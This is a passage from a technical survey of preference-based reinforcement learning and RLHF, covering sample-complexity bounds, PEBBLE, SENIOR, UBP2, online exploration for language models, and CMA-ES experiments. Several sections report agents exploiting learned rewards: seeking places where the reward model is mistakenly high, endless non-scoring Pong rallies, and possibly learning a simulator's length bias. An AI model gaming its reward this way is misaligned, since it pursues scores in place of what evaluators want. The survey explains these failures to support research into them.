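Another problem with Zhan's method is that finding the most informative pair of policies is computationally intractable in general, even when the environment's dynamics are known exactly. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with random exploration. In each round, the program draws a random set of reward weights, favouring directions in which its estimate is still uncertain. It trains a policy on those weights and has the expert compare a run of that policy with a run of the previous one.

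The basic version finds a near-optimal policy after on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons. This bound has one more factor of d than Zhan's but one fewer factor of κ, so with 10 features and a κ of 150, it is 15 times smaller. The reward must again be a weighted sum of known features, and the answers must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The method works in any environment for which the designer has a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy for any such reward.

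Asking in every round keeps the expert waiting while the agent trains. The improved version collects many pairs of runs first and selects questions from them by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most useful measurements in advance. For each pair, let x be the difference between the two runs' features. The program keeps a matrix

V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …

with one term for each question and a small starting value λI. The larger the determinant of V, the smaller the region in which the true weights probably lie. A D-optimal design is a set of questions that makes this determinant as large as possible. Unlike information gain, the determinant doesn't depend on the answers, so the program can choose a whole batch before hearing any of them.

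Suppose a batch contains ten pairs of runs. The runs differ by one unit of speed in nine pairs and by one unit of smoothness in the tenth. If V starts with 1s on its diagonal, asking about every pair once raises the entries to 10 and 2, for a determinant of 20. The program instead picks whichever question raises the determinant most, so it alternates between speed and smoothness. After seven questions the entries are 5 and 4, the determinant is also 20, and the program stops.

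Saving three questions in this example means asking about the same smoothness pair at least three times. In the theory, each repeat counts as new evidence, but a person who remembers the pair may just repeat their earlier answer.

The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time. Choosing questions by experimental design does not lower the worst-case number of questions, but it can help in easier cases. Schlaginhaufen's team tested this on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole, where a program answered the questions using the true reward. Over ten runs, the version with experimental design performed best and needed significantly fewer questions than the versions without it.

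### Rewards that are not weighted sums

When a weighted sum of features cannot capture the expert's preferences, a more flexible model is needed. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) use a kernel, a formula for how similar two situations are. They assume that the reward and the environment's dynamics vary smoothly with this similarity, and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, the expert watches two complete runs and gives one answer.

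Their method is the first for this setting whose average loss provably shrinks towards zero for every kernel in a widely used family called Matérn. Its computing time also grows at a manageable rate. After K answers, the bound on average loss is of order

K^(−(b−1)² / (2b(b+1)))

where b is larger for smoother functions and smaller when each situation has more dimensions. For very smooth functions, halving the bound takes about four times as many answers, as in the simpler problems. When b is 2, it takes 4,096 times as many. The true requirement may be much lower, since nobody has established the best possible rate for this setting. For now, the result shows that such learning is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it to be cheap.

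### Why a small grid needed only 30 answers

For 25 states, 5 actions and an ε of 0.1, the leading term SA/ε² is 12,500, ignoring constants, logarithms and the scale of the reward. A 2014 grid experiment by Akrour and colleagues, with the same number of states and actions, needed only about 30 answers. The figures are compatible because the lower bound describes the hardest problems of a given size, in which testing one action may provide no information about the others. The 2014 grid was much easier, since a cell's value halved with each step away from the goal and many routes led towards it.

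The program also started with useful assumptions that reduced the number of weights it had to learn from 125, one for each combination of state and action, to 25, one for each cell.

The simulated user's answers were also informative. The most competent version erred on 12 percent of pairs that differed by 0.1 in utility, so each of those answers carried up to 0.47 bits. The Bradley-Terry model gives 0.0018 bits for the same numerical gap, about 260 times less. This ratio is rough because the two utility scales differ, but it shows how much a bound can depend on reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the Bradley-Terry figure to 0.16 bits without changing which policy is best.

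A test by Xu and colleagues shows the effect of noise more directly. Their agent crossed a 4×4 grid by moving right or down, and the program could use two to eight runs per non-goal state, or 30 to 120 runs in total. SA/ε² for this grid is 3,200. Their method almost always found the best policy when the simulated answers were nearly error-free, but its results varied widely when the answers were noisier.

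Akrour's experiment also had a looser standard of success than a theorem, which has to guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability on every problem it covers. The figure of 30 answers comes from average performance on one grid. Thirty answers contain at most 30 bits, or 1.2 bits for each of the 25 weights, which is only slightly more than is needed to label each weight high or low. The program therefore cannot have learned the user's utility in much detail, but it could reach the goal with a rough idea of which cells were valuable.

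The finite bound often doesn't apply to larger systems. The simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues trained with 700 comparisons have continuous positions and speeds, so S is infinite. The guarantees for weighted sums of known features don't cover the reward networks either, so none of these theorems could have been used to predict that 700 comparisons would be enough.

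## Optimising the learned objective with reinforcement learning

After fitting an objective to the expert's answers, the program still has to find a policy that scores well on it. In principle it can use any reinforcement learning algorithm, because the learned objective gives a number for each step, as a hand-written reward does. But most of these algorithms assume that the reward stays the same throughout training and is correct everywhere, and a reward model that the program keeps refitting meets neither condition.

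The level of the learned rewards is arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two clips' total rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't change its predictions if the clips are equally long. But if a run can end early, adding 5 per step can lead the agent to prolong the run, and subtracting 5 can lead it to end the run at once.

The learned reward changes as the expert answers more questions. An action that earned 0.8 may earn −0.3 after the next 50 answers, and whatever the agent learned from the old reward is then out of date. The learned reward is also least reliable in situations that the expert hasn't judged. Since the agent searches for high rewards, it will tend to find situations where the learned reward is mistakenly high.

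### Starting again after every answer

The shifting reward caused little trouble in the small experiments of 2014, because the program could solve the whole problem again after each answer. In the method of Akrour and colleagues, the program drew one plausible set of feature weights and found the best policy for it. It then supposed that the expert preferred this policy's behaviour to the best so far, averaged the weights that were still plausible, and found the best policy for the average. It repeated this until the expected utility of selection stopped rising, which took fewer than ten rounds. It ran the whole procedure from ten starting points. The reward stayed fixed within each round, so each round was an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

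In one of the tasks, cartpole, a cart has to move so that the pole attached to it stays upright. The state was the pole's angle and angular speed, and the cart had three actions. Nine features each measured how much time the pole spent near a particular combination of angle and speed, with later steps counting for less. A simulated user preferred whichever attempt lasted longer, but occasionally made mistakes. Over 48 runs, the program needed two interactions on average, regardless of how often the user made mistakes. An earlier method by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had needed about 15 questions to keep the pole up for 1,400 steps.

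Two yes-or-no answers were enough, even though they cannot determine nine weights, because the program mainly had to learn that the feature nearest the balanced position was worth the most. The optimiser could then work out how to keep the pole there. To do this, it estimated how the cart moves, using 33,000 recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.

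The humanoid robot Nao had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. Akrour's team divided the problem into 13 states in a smaller version and 20 in a larger one, gave the robot three actions, and estimated from 1,000 random transitions where each action led. Averaged over five runs, the robot needed 10 interactions in the smaller version and 24 in the larger one. The larger version was harder partly because the shortest route to the target took ten actions instead of five, and ten was all the robot could take in one attempt.

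None of the recorded transitions counted as interactions, because nobody had to judge them:

| Task | Interactions | Recorded transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 | 33,000 |
| Grid of 25 cells | 30 | 1,000 |
| Nao, 13 states | 10 | 1,000 |
| Nao, 20 states | 24 | 1,000 |

The program collected these transitions once and reused them for every objective it tried. They remain valid when the objective changes because they record only what the cart does, which doesn't depend on what the expert wants. However, collecting them with random actions might be unsafe on a physical machine. The cartpole optimiser, a value-based method called least-squares policy iteration, failed on the bicycle task, where the team used an evolutionary search instead.

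### Training while the reward changes

An Atari agent that trains for 50 million steps cannot start again after every answer. Christiano and colleagues instead ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's runs and sends them to a person.
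3. The reward networks train on all the answers they have received and pass their new weights back to the agent.

The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" therefore uses policy-gradient methods. These run the current policy for a while, make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, then discard the data and run the new policy. Each update uses fresh behaviour scored by a recent reward model, so outdated rewards have little influence. The simulated robots were trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy, and the Atari agents with advantage actor-critic.

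The scale of the predicted rewards is arbitrary, so the program subtracted their average and divided by their standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 20, 40 and 60. The robots' rewards kept the resulting standard deviation of 1, but the Atari rewards were scaled to a standard deviation of 0.05, which allowed the team to keep the training settings it used with the games' real scores.

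The team's one other change to TRPO's settings was to adjust the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. TRPO normally explores enough because its policy changes slowly. But if the reward changes after the policy has settled on one way of acting, the agent may no longer try the actions that now earn more reward. A bonus of 0.01 on most of the robot tasks kept the agent's actions somewhat random.

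In the standard versions of these tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over or the player dies. Christiano's team found that this reveals information about the goal even when the agent cannot see the reward, so they replaced the robots' early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the answers. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each game from the agent and blacked out the score on the screen.

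The timing of the questions was a compromise. The reward model has to be reasonably good from the start, or the agent may learn a bad policy that it cannot unlearn, but it also needs answers about behaviour that appears only later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. For Atari, the program collected 500 comparisons before training began and then asked less and less often, at a rate roughly proportional to

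5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half after 5 million frames and to an eleventh after 50 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run with 5,500 answers it had dropped the first 2,500. Later methods keep to a similar timetable. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also ask for more feedback early in training and take their clips from the 50 most recent runs.

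With 700 simulated answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although their training was less stable and varied more between runs. On the Atari games Pong and BeamRider, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with 3,300 simulated answers. On Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close to it. They never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout, though they improved a great deal on both.

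The researchers gave 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, and 800 to teach a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward while standing on one leg.

### What goes wrong when the questions stop

The Pong agents that kept up endless rallies without scoring came from a version of the experiment in which all the questions came at the start. For Atari this meant about 5,000 simulated answers, nearly as many as in the full method, but all about an untrained agent. The reward model then stayed fixed while the agent trained. Agents trained this way performed poorly, and some of their behaviour was bizarre.

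In Pong, a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses a point by missing it. An untrained player misses constantly and seldom scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won. The reward model had learned that losing points was bad but not that scoring was good, and an agent could do very well by that measure if it never missed the ball.

Christiano's team attributed the problem to the agent's changing behaviour, which takes it into states absent from the early clips. More answers about those clips would not have helped much. A few dozen comparisons between endless rallies and rallies that end in a point might have helped, but the expert can make them only once the agent has started to produce such rallies.

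### Reusing old experience

Policy-gradient methods are robust because they use each environment step once and then discard it. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued that this wastes human answers as well as environment steps. An agent that learns slowly produces mediocre behaviour for longer, and the person has to keep judging it.

An off-policy algorithm can learn from steps taken by earlier versions of the policy, which it keeps in a store called a replay buffer. PEBBLE uses one named soft actor-critic (SAC). A network called the critic estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows action a in state s, by moving its estimate towards

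r + γ·V(s′)

Here r is the reward stored with the step, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the current estimate of its value. The policy learns to favour actions with a high Q while staying somewhat random.

The difficulty is the stored r. If the reward model gave a movement 0.8 last time and gives it −0.3 now, the buffer contains both figures for nearly identical steps. The critic then settles somewhere between them and is wrong under either version of the reward. PEBBLE's remedy is to go back and correct the records:

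1. **Explore without a reward.** For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
2. **Ask.** The person compares a batch of clip pairs, and the program refits three reward networks to all the answers so far.
3. **Relabel.** The program recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer with the new networks.
4. **Train.** The agent goes on acting, and SAC learns from random samples of the buffer. On the walking and running tasks, the program returned to step 2 every 20,000 steps.

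The bonus in step 1 is log‖s − sₖ‖, where ‖s − sₖ‖ is the distance from the current state s to its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer. It is high in rarely visited regions and falls as the agent visits them more. This stage gets the robot moving in various coherent ways before anyone has to judge it. Otherwise, the first clips would show random twitching, and a person could hardly say which clip was better.

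Relabelling works because, as in the cartpole experiment, a record of what happened stays true when the objective changes. It takes some computation but no new environment steps or answers from the expert. PEBBLE also limits each reward network's output to between −1 and 1, which keeps the reward scale from drifting far.

Lee's team compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their own version of the 2017 method with a more recent policy-gradient algorithm. They tested both on three walking and running robots, with ten runs each, and a program gave the answers. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. Comparing each method with its own underlying algorithm is fair because SAC learns faster than PPO.

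The number of answers depended heavily on the task:

| Tasks in the PEBBLE experiments | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Three walking and running robots | 400 to 1,400 | a program |
| Four simpler robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window | 2,500 to 10,000 | a program |
| Opening a drawer; sweeping an object into a hole | 25,000 to 50,000 | a program |
| One-legged robot doing a backflip | 50 | the researchers |
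| Cart swinging a pole around | 50 | the researchers |
| Four-legged robot waving a front leg | 200 | the researchers |

At four seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person about 56 hours, so the hardest arm tasks were still impractical for most real users to teach. The backflip, however, took only 50 answers, down from 900 in 2017. Researchers taught the robot in both studies, but neither study scored the flips, so their quality may differ.

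Lee's team added PEBBLE's two main components one at a time on the four-legged robot. Relabelling made a large difference, and reward-free exploration sped up learning and improved the final result. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on two of the three robots, so it is useful even to an algorithm that cannot reuse old steps.

Relabelling is now a standard remedy. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a traffic controller that learns from a language model's preferences instead of a person's. The controller also recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes.

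### Exploring where the person's preferences point

PEBBLE's agent explores deliberately only at the beginning, then relies on SAC's randomness to find behaviour worth asking the expert about. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several successors, including Hu and colleagues' method, which asks about recent behaviour, and RUNE, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting situations where its reward networks disagree.

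Disagreement attracts the agent to anything unfamiliar, including places of no interest to the person. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, tried to focus the exploration. Their bonus depends on

(how common a position is in the clips used for preferences) / (how common it is in the agent's own experience)

where the position is that of the robot's hand. The bonus is highest for positions that are well represented in the preference data but that the agent has seldom visited, and it fades as training goes on. SENIOR also changes the questions. It discards clips in which the hand hardly moves, and then picks pairs in which the hand moves in clearly different directions.

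The team added SENIOR both to PEBBLE and to another method, MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic trained on it predicts the person's answers. They compared seven methods on six simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as locking a door and opening a window. These are the average success rates, in percent, over five runs of each task:

| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
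|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48 | 53 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 45 | 53 |
| MRN | 50 | 54 |
| RUNE | 56 | 60 |
| RUNE with MRN | 59 | 70 |
| SENIOR with PEBBLE | 76 | 86 |
| SENIOR with MRN | 88 | 97 |

The best version had a higher success rate after 500,000 steps than any older method had after a million. Ni's team also reports better results than the other methods on four tasks with a physical robot.

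The simulations did not test one of SENIOR's main aims, which was to make clips easier for people to compare. Ni's team chose clips with distinct movements partly for this reason, but a program made the comparisons and always picked the clip with the higher reward, however similar the two were. The gain must therefore come from exploration and more informative clips, and real users might benefit more than the program did.

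The table also shows that results on one family of tasks are a poor guide to results on another. Hu and colleagues' method clearly outperformed its rivals on walking and running tasks in its own paper, but it does no better than PEBBLE here. It reached 90 percent on locking a door and only 26 percent on closing a window, where PEBBLE reached 60.

### Planning with a learned model of the environment

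The deep learning methods described so far all have the agent try actions and see what reward the reward model predicts. The alternative is to learn how the environment works and plan ahead, as the 2014 program did with its recorded transitions. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with neural networks and starts with no recorded data.

UBP2 trains three groups of networks. One predicts the next state, one the reward, and one the value of the states beyond the planning horizon. Before each action, it imagines 512 possible sequences of 7 or 11 actions, keeps the best 64, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process for six rounds. It takes the first action of the resulting plan and then plans again. The score of an imagined sequence of H actions is

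Σ γᵗ·(r + λ₁·σ_r + λ₂·σ_d) + γᴴ·(q + λ₃·σ_q)

The sum runs over the steps of the sequence. At each step, r is the average predicted reward, σ_r the uncertainty about that reward and σ_d the uncertainty about the next state. The last term adds the predicted value q of what follows the plan, with its uncertainty σ_q. The program adjusts the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ during training.

Uncertainty raises the score, so the agent seeks out situations it does not understand if they might be good. When no questions remain, the agent stops planning, and an ordinary policy trained alongside the planner chooses the actions. The program calculates rewards with the current networks whenever it needs them, instead of storing them in the buffer. This has the same effect as relabelling.

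Nabail's team tested UBP2 on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, with 10 or 15 runs per task and a program answering the questions. The limit on questions ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Limits vary widely in this field, and *PB²* (2025) allows only 4 to 20 questions in its simple navigation tasks. Averaged over a million steps of training, UBP2's success rate was 76.1 percent, compared with 61.6 for MRN and 60.8 for RUNE. This average covers the whole of training, so it reflects how quickly a method learns as well as how good its final policy is. UBP2 was still far from solving the hardest tasks, averaging 36.4 percent on sweeping and 29.9 on hammering.

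Switching off parts of the method shows where the gain came from:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1 |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5 |
| No bonus for uncertainty about later value | 74.3 |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the next state | 69.8 |
| Ordinary choice of questions | 69.3 |
| None of these four parts | 62.6 |

The last version still plans with a learned model but does barely better than MRN and RUNE, which do not plan, so planning alone contributed little. Most of the improvement came from exploring the unknown and from the choice of questions. The bonus for uncertainty about the reward added only 0.6 points, which chance could easily produce with five runs per task. The bonus may be redundant because the choice of questions already accounts for that uncertainty.

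The rule for choosing questions adds the average predicted chance that the first clip wins to the networks' disagreement about it, which is odd by the standards of information gain. A pair scores 1 if every network gives the first clip a 100 percent chance of winning. A pair with an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores only 0.9, though the program would learn far more from the expert's answer. The rule still beat selection by disagreement and selection by entropy on the difficult tasks where the team compared them, possibly because it keeps promising behaviour among the clips the expert judges.

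UBP2's lead has some limits. The team tuned its planning horizon for each task, and performance can depend heavily on that choice. On the sweeping task, lengthening the horizon from 7 to 11 steps cut the success rate from 36.4 to 15.0 percent. With camera images as input, UBP2 outperformed the methods without planning on a walking robot but did worse than them on a running one.

The uncertainty estimates also predicted danger poorly, so they may not be good enough to keep a robot safe even if they are good enough to direct exploration. When the team reversed the sign of the bonus after training, so that the agent avoided whatever it was unsure of, success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7 to 30.8 percent.

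### Language models that never try the best answer

The same difficulties arise when the policy is a language model. The prompt is the state, the response is the behaviour, and a person compares two responses to the same prompt. Developers have mostly trained these systems offline, collecting all the comparisons before training, as in the Pong experiment that went wrong. Online training, which collects new comparisons as the model learns, raises the problem of exploration again, because the model could write an enormous number of responses to any prompt and people only judge the kinds it still produces.

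*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that adding a bonus for uncertainty does not always solve this. The method it analyses, VPO, favours responses whose value relative to a fixed reference is uncertain. Suppose there are three possible responses, a good one worth 1 and two bad ones worth 0, and the good one is the reference. If the good response does not come up early on, the model keeps choosing the bad ones, because nobody has compared them with the good one. VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the same policy, so the person compares one bad response with the other, which does not reduce the uncertainty about their value relative to the good one.

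The policy has at least a 16 percent chance of remaining at least half a point short of the best policy for exp(r/β)/2 rounds. Here r is the largest possible reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If r/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing the new policy with the original model is no better when the original is poor, because the new response then wins nearly every time and the answers contain little information. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, as Wu and Sun do in their theoretical method. Li and Yan prove that this avoids the exponential delay, but only for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

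Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address a related problem. After a few unfavourable comparisons, a model may abandon a whole type of response that contains some excellent examples. Their method, DEPO, keeps a record of how thoroughly past comparisons have covered each direction in a space of features, using the same kind of matrix V as optimal experimental design. Its bonus for a pair of responses is proportional to

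√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

where x is the difference between their features. If V has entries of 10 for speed and 2 for smoothness, as in the earlier example with pairs of robot runs, a pair that differs by one unit of speed gets 0.32 and one that differs by one unit of smoothness gets 0.71. For language models, the features come from the network's own internal activity. Zhang's team reports consistent improvements over other exploration methods. DEPO adjusts the language model directly, with no separate reward model.

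### Four training schedules compared

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much the timing and choice of questions matter for a language model. The team, at Google DeepMind, started from a Gemma model with about 9 billion parameters that had already learned from written examples. They trained it in four ways:

| Schedule | Which model writes the responses | When training takes place |
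|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | The latest version | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | The latest version | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The latest version | After every 64 choices, with pairs picked by disagreement |

Each schedule could use up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses for each. A reward model predicts p, the probability that response Y beats response Y′, and the language model's weights θ change by

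(p − ½ + ε)·∇ ln π(Y) − β·∇KL

The term ∇ ln π(Y) is the direction that makes response Y more likely. The update uses the predicted probability p instead of the reward, whose scale is arbitrary, because the signal p − ½ always lies between −½ and ½. The KL term keeps the model near a running average of its own recent weights, so that no single update moves it far.

The team calls the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.8. The program uses each pair in both orders, so without the nudge the winner gets a signal of 0.3 and the loser gets −0.3. If ε were 0.02, for example, they would get 0.32 and −0.28. These no longer cancel, so overall the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat the kinds of response it already gives.

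Without this small change, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the model or training more slowly avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than making the change. The team also tried training online without a reward model, but the best version they found was not competitive.

In the information-directed schedule, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. A group of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicts the winner of each pair, and the program shows the expert the pair on which the predictions vary most. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) used the same criterion with three networks and found that it sometimes made performance worse. The larger group gives a much finer estimate of uncertainty, and because the networks share most of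 the reward model, they add well under 5 percent to its size.

The team then measured how often each trained model's response would win against the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed schedule was the most efficient, matching offline training on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. According to Asghari's team, earlier work of this kind achieved gains of two to five times.

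A simulator answered all of these questions in place of people. It was a reward model built on a larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on human feedback. It scored each response and drew the winner at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner's reward model assumes the same formula, so it was never tested on the circular preferences, shifting standards and systematic errors found in people's answers. The simulator was also used to evaluate the final models. If it had a bias, such as favouring longer responses, a model that learned the bias would have scored better. The tenfold saving is therefore solid evidence of how efficiently each schedule learns fixed and consistent preferences, but the saving with people could be smaller.

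A simulator also returns choices immediately. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds. With human judges, training would have to pause in each round until all 64 answers arrived, whereas offline training needs only one such wait.

The paper's most striking figure is a thousandfold gain, with a million choices in the information-directed schedule doing the work of a billion offline. This is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each schedule's results,

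win rate = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and extended both curves beyond the data. For the information-directed schedule, a million choices is five times the number of training prompts in the experiment. For offline training, a billion is 5,000 times that number, and a small error in b would change the answer enormously.

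## Optimising the learned objective with evolutionary methods

An evolutionary method needs less from an objective than reinforcement learning does. It tries a batch of candidates, keeps the better ones, makes varied copies of them and repeats. It only has to know which candidates are better, so it works without gradients and without a reward for each step. That order can come from a learned objective, but it can also come straight from a person. Researchers have combined evolution with human judgement in three ways:

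| Arrangement | What evolves | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive evolution | Policies | Judges every candidate |
| Evolution on a learned objective | Policies | Answers a few questions, from which the program learns to score candidates |
| Evolution of reward programs | Reward functions written as code | Judges policies trained on those rewards |

Interactive evolution goes back at least to 1986, when Richard Dawkins wrote a program that let its user breed stick figures by repeatedly choosing among mutated offspring. Robot behaviour takes longer to judge than a stick figure, which a person can assess at a glance, and users tire of watching it.

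### How CMA-ES works

The best-known method for evolving lists of numbers, such as the weights of a small neural network, is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed it, and their 2001 paper is the usual reference. It keeps a mean m, which is its current best guess, a step size σ, and a covariance matrix C, which describes the shape of the cloud of candidates around the mean. Each generation has four steps:

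1. **Sample.** Draw λ candidates x = m + σz, where z is a random vector with covariance C.
2. **Rank.** Run every candidate and sort them from best to worst.
3. **Move the mean.** Replace m with a weighted average of the best half, in which better candidates get larger weights w₁, w₂ and so on.
4. **Adapt the covariance.** Stretch the cloud in the directions that led to good candidates.

In simplified form, the fourth step is

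C ← (1 − c)·C + c·(w₁z₁z₁ᵀ + w₂z₂z₂ᵀ + …)

where z₁ is the random step that produced the best candidate, z₂ the step that produced the second best, and c a learning rate. The full method also tracks the path of the mean over several generations. If the mean keeps moving the same way, the step size grows, and if its moves cancel out, the step size shrinks.

Suppose we are optimising two parameters, with a mean of (0, 0), σ equal to 1 and an identity covariance matrix. Of four candidates, the best is (2, 1) and the second best is (1, 1). With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the new mean is (1.67, 1). If c is 0.2, the variance of the first parameter rises from 1 to 1.4, the variance of the second stays at 1, and the covariance between them rises from 0 to 0.33. The next candidates will vary more in the first parameter, and the two parameters will tend to rise or fall together.

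CMA-ES uses the scores only to rank the candidates, so doubling every score changes nothing. The arbitrary scale of a learned objective therefore doesn't matter here, although Christiano's team had to normalise it for reinforcement learning.

The usual default population is

λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋

where n is the number of parameters and the brackets mean rounding down. For 210 parameters this gives 20 candidates, so a search of 100 generations needs 2,000 evaluations. A person could not supply them. Finding the order of the best ten out of 20 takes at least 40 yes-or-no comparisons, even without mistakes, so 100 generations would take about 4,000. A learned objective can score all 2,000 candidates without asking anybody.

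### Riding a bicycle after 15 answers

In a 2014 experiment by Akrour and colleagues, a small neural network with 210 parameters had to keep a simulated bicycle upright for up to 30,000 steps. Its inputs were the angle and angular speed of the bicycle and of the handlebars, and its outputs were the turning force on the handlebars and the rider's shift of weight on the saddle. A simulated user compared each new ride with the best one so far, and CMA-ES searched for parameters that scored well on the utility fitted to those comparisons.

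The program needed about 15 interactions on average over 21 runs, and each run took less than a minute of computing. At 40 steps a second, a person would need about four hours just to watch 2,000 early falls and ten weeks of full-time work to watch 2,000 complete rides.

The earlier method of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli needed about 20 queries, with only five actions to choose from. Akrour and colleagues attribute their improvement to learning a utility over behaviour instead of over policy parameters, which cut the number of parameters to learn by a factor of five. The query counts are not quite comparable, because Wilson's team showed short clips and Akrour's team showed whole rides.

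Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which had solved the cartpole task, failed to produce a decent bicycle controller from the learned utility. LSPI estimates the value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. It fits these estimates by minimising the average squared error, but the quality of the resulting policy depends on the largest error. Suppose 999 of 1,000 estimates are exact and the last is wrong by 1. The average squared error is only 0.001, but if the wrong estimate is for a bicycle that is starting to tip, the rider may steer the wrong way and fall every time.

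The team proposed this explanation for a failure in preliminary experiments and did not test it separately, but it fits how CMA-ES works. CMA-ES scores each controller on the whole ride, without estimating the value of individual actions, so a controller that falls ranks low whatever the cause. However, it needs a simulator that can run any controller from the start, whereas LSPI can learn from recorded transitions.

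Akrour and colleagues call this the low-noise setting, but the maximum threshold M was 1, both for the simulated user and in the program's assumptions, which was the value for the least competent user in their grid experiment. They report that results got gradually worse as the noise increased.

### Evolution without a learned objective

CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, never matched APRIL in the 2012 experiments. Akrour and colleagues ran it with default settings directly on the simulated expert's rankings and counted every behaviour it showed. On the cancer problem it stayed far from the target even when the patients responded predictably, and with more random variation its results were too poor to fit on the plot.

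The population sizes largely explain this. The default CMA-ES population is 14 for the mountain car, which has 37 weights, and 21 for the cancer treatment, which has 397. After the 15 behaviours that APRIL needed, CMA-ES would have moved its mean once on the mountain car and would not have finished its first generation on the cancer problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the search would have failed with more time.

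CMA-ES also discards most of the expert's feedback. After each generation, it retains the old rankings only through their effect on the mean, step size and covariance. A learned objective is fitted to all the expert's answers and can use them to score candidates the expert has never seen.

### Teaching a robot cup-and-ball

Direct evolution can still be practical when the search starts close to a solution. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people with little experience of robots teach a humanoid Pepper robot to play cup-and-ball, swinging a ball on a string into a cup attached to its hand. The movement had 50 parameters, ten weights for each of five arm joints. An experimenter first guided the arm through a swing that just failed to land the ball in the cup, and every participant started from that movement.

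One group rated each attempt from one to five stars. After every ten ratings, a variant of CMA-ES moved the mean of the search distribution towards the better attempts. Full CMA-ES also learns the shape of the distribution, but this variant only shrinks it on a fixed schedule. The other group compared two attempts at a time, one made by adding a random change to the mean and the other by subtracting the same change. The attempt they picked as better became the new mean. Both distributions shrank at the same rate per attempt, but 80 attempts allowed eight updates with star ratings and 40 with comparisons. A session ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

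| | Star ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First hit, people judging | attempt 36 | attempt 19 |
| Share of hits, people judging | 18 percent | 30 percent |
| First hit, cameras judging | attempt 24 | attempt 28 |
| Share of hits, cameras judging | 25 percent | 19 percent |

When people did the judging, comparisons were significantly better on both measures. Sessions lasted six to seven minutes in both groups, and participants found the two methods equally demanding and usable.

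This first experiment changed the feedback and the optimiser together, so either could have caused the difference. As a check, the cameras measured how far the ball passed from the centre of the cup, and the feedback was either that distance or which of two attempts was better. With this feedback, the star-rating optimiser reached its first hit about as soon as the other optimiser and had significantly more hits overall. Hindemith and colleagues concluded that the people's feedback had caused the difference, not the optimiser.

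The camera results rule out the simplest alternative, that the star-rating optimiser is worse with any kind of feedback. But the cameras gave it exact distances, while people could only give it one of five ratings. It may just be more sensitive than the other optimiser to coarse or shifting scores. Rounding the cameras' distances to five levels would have tested this.

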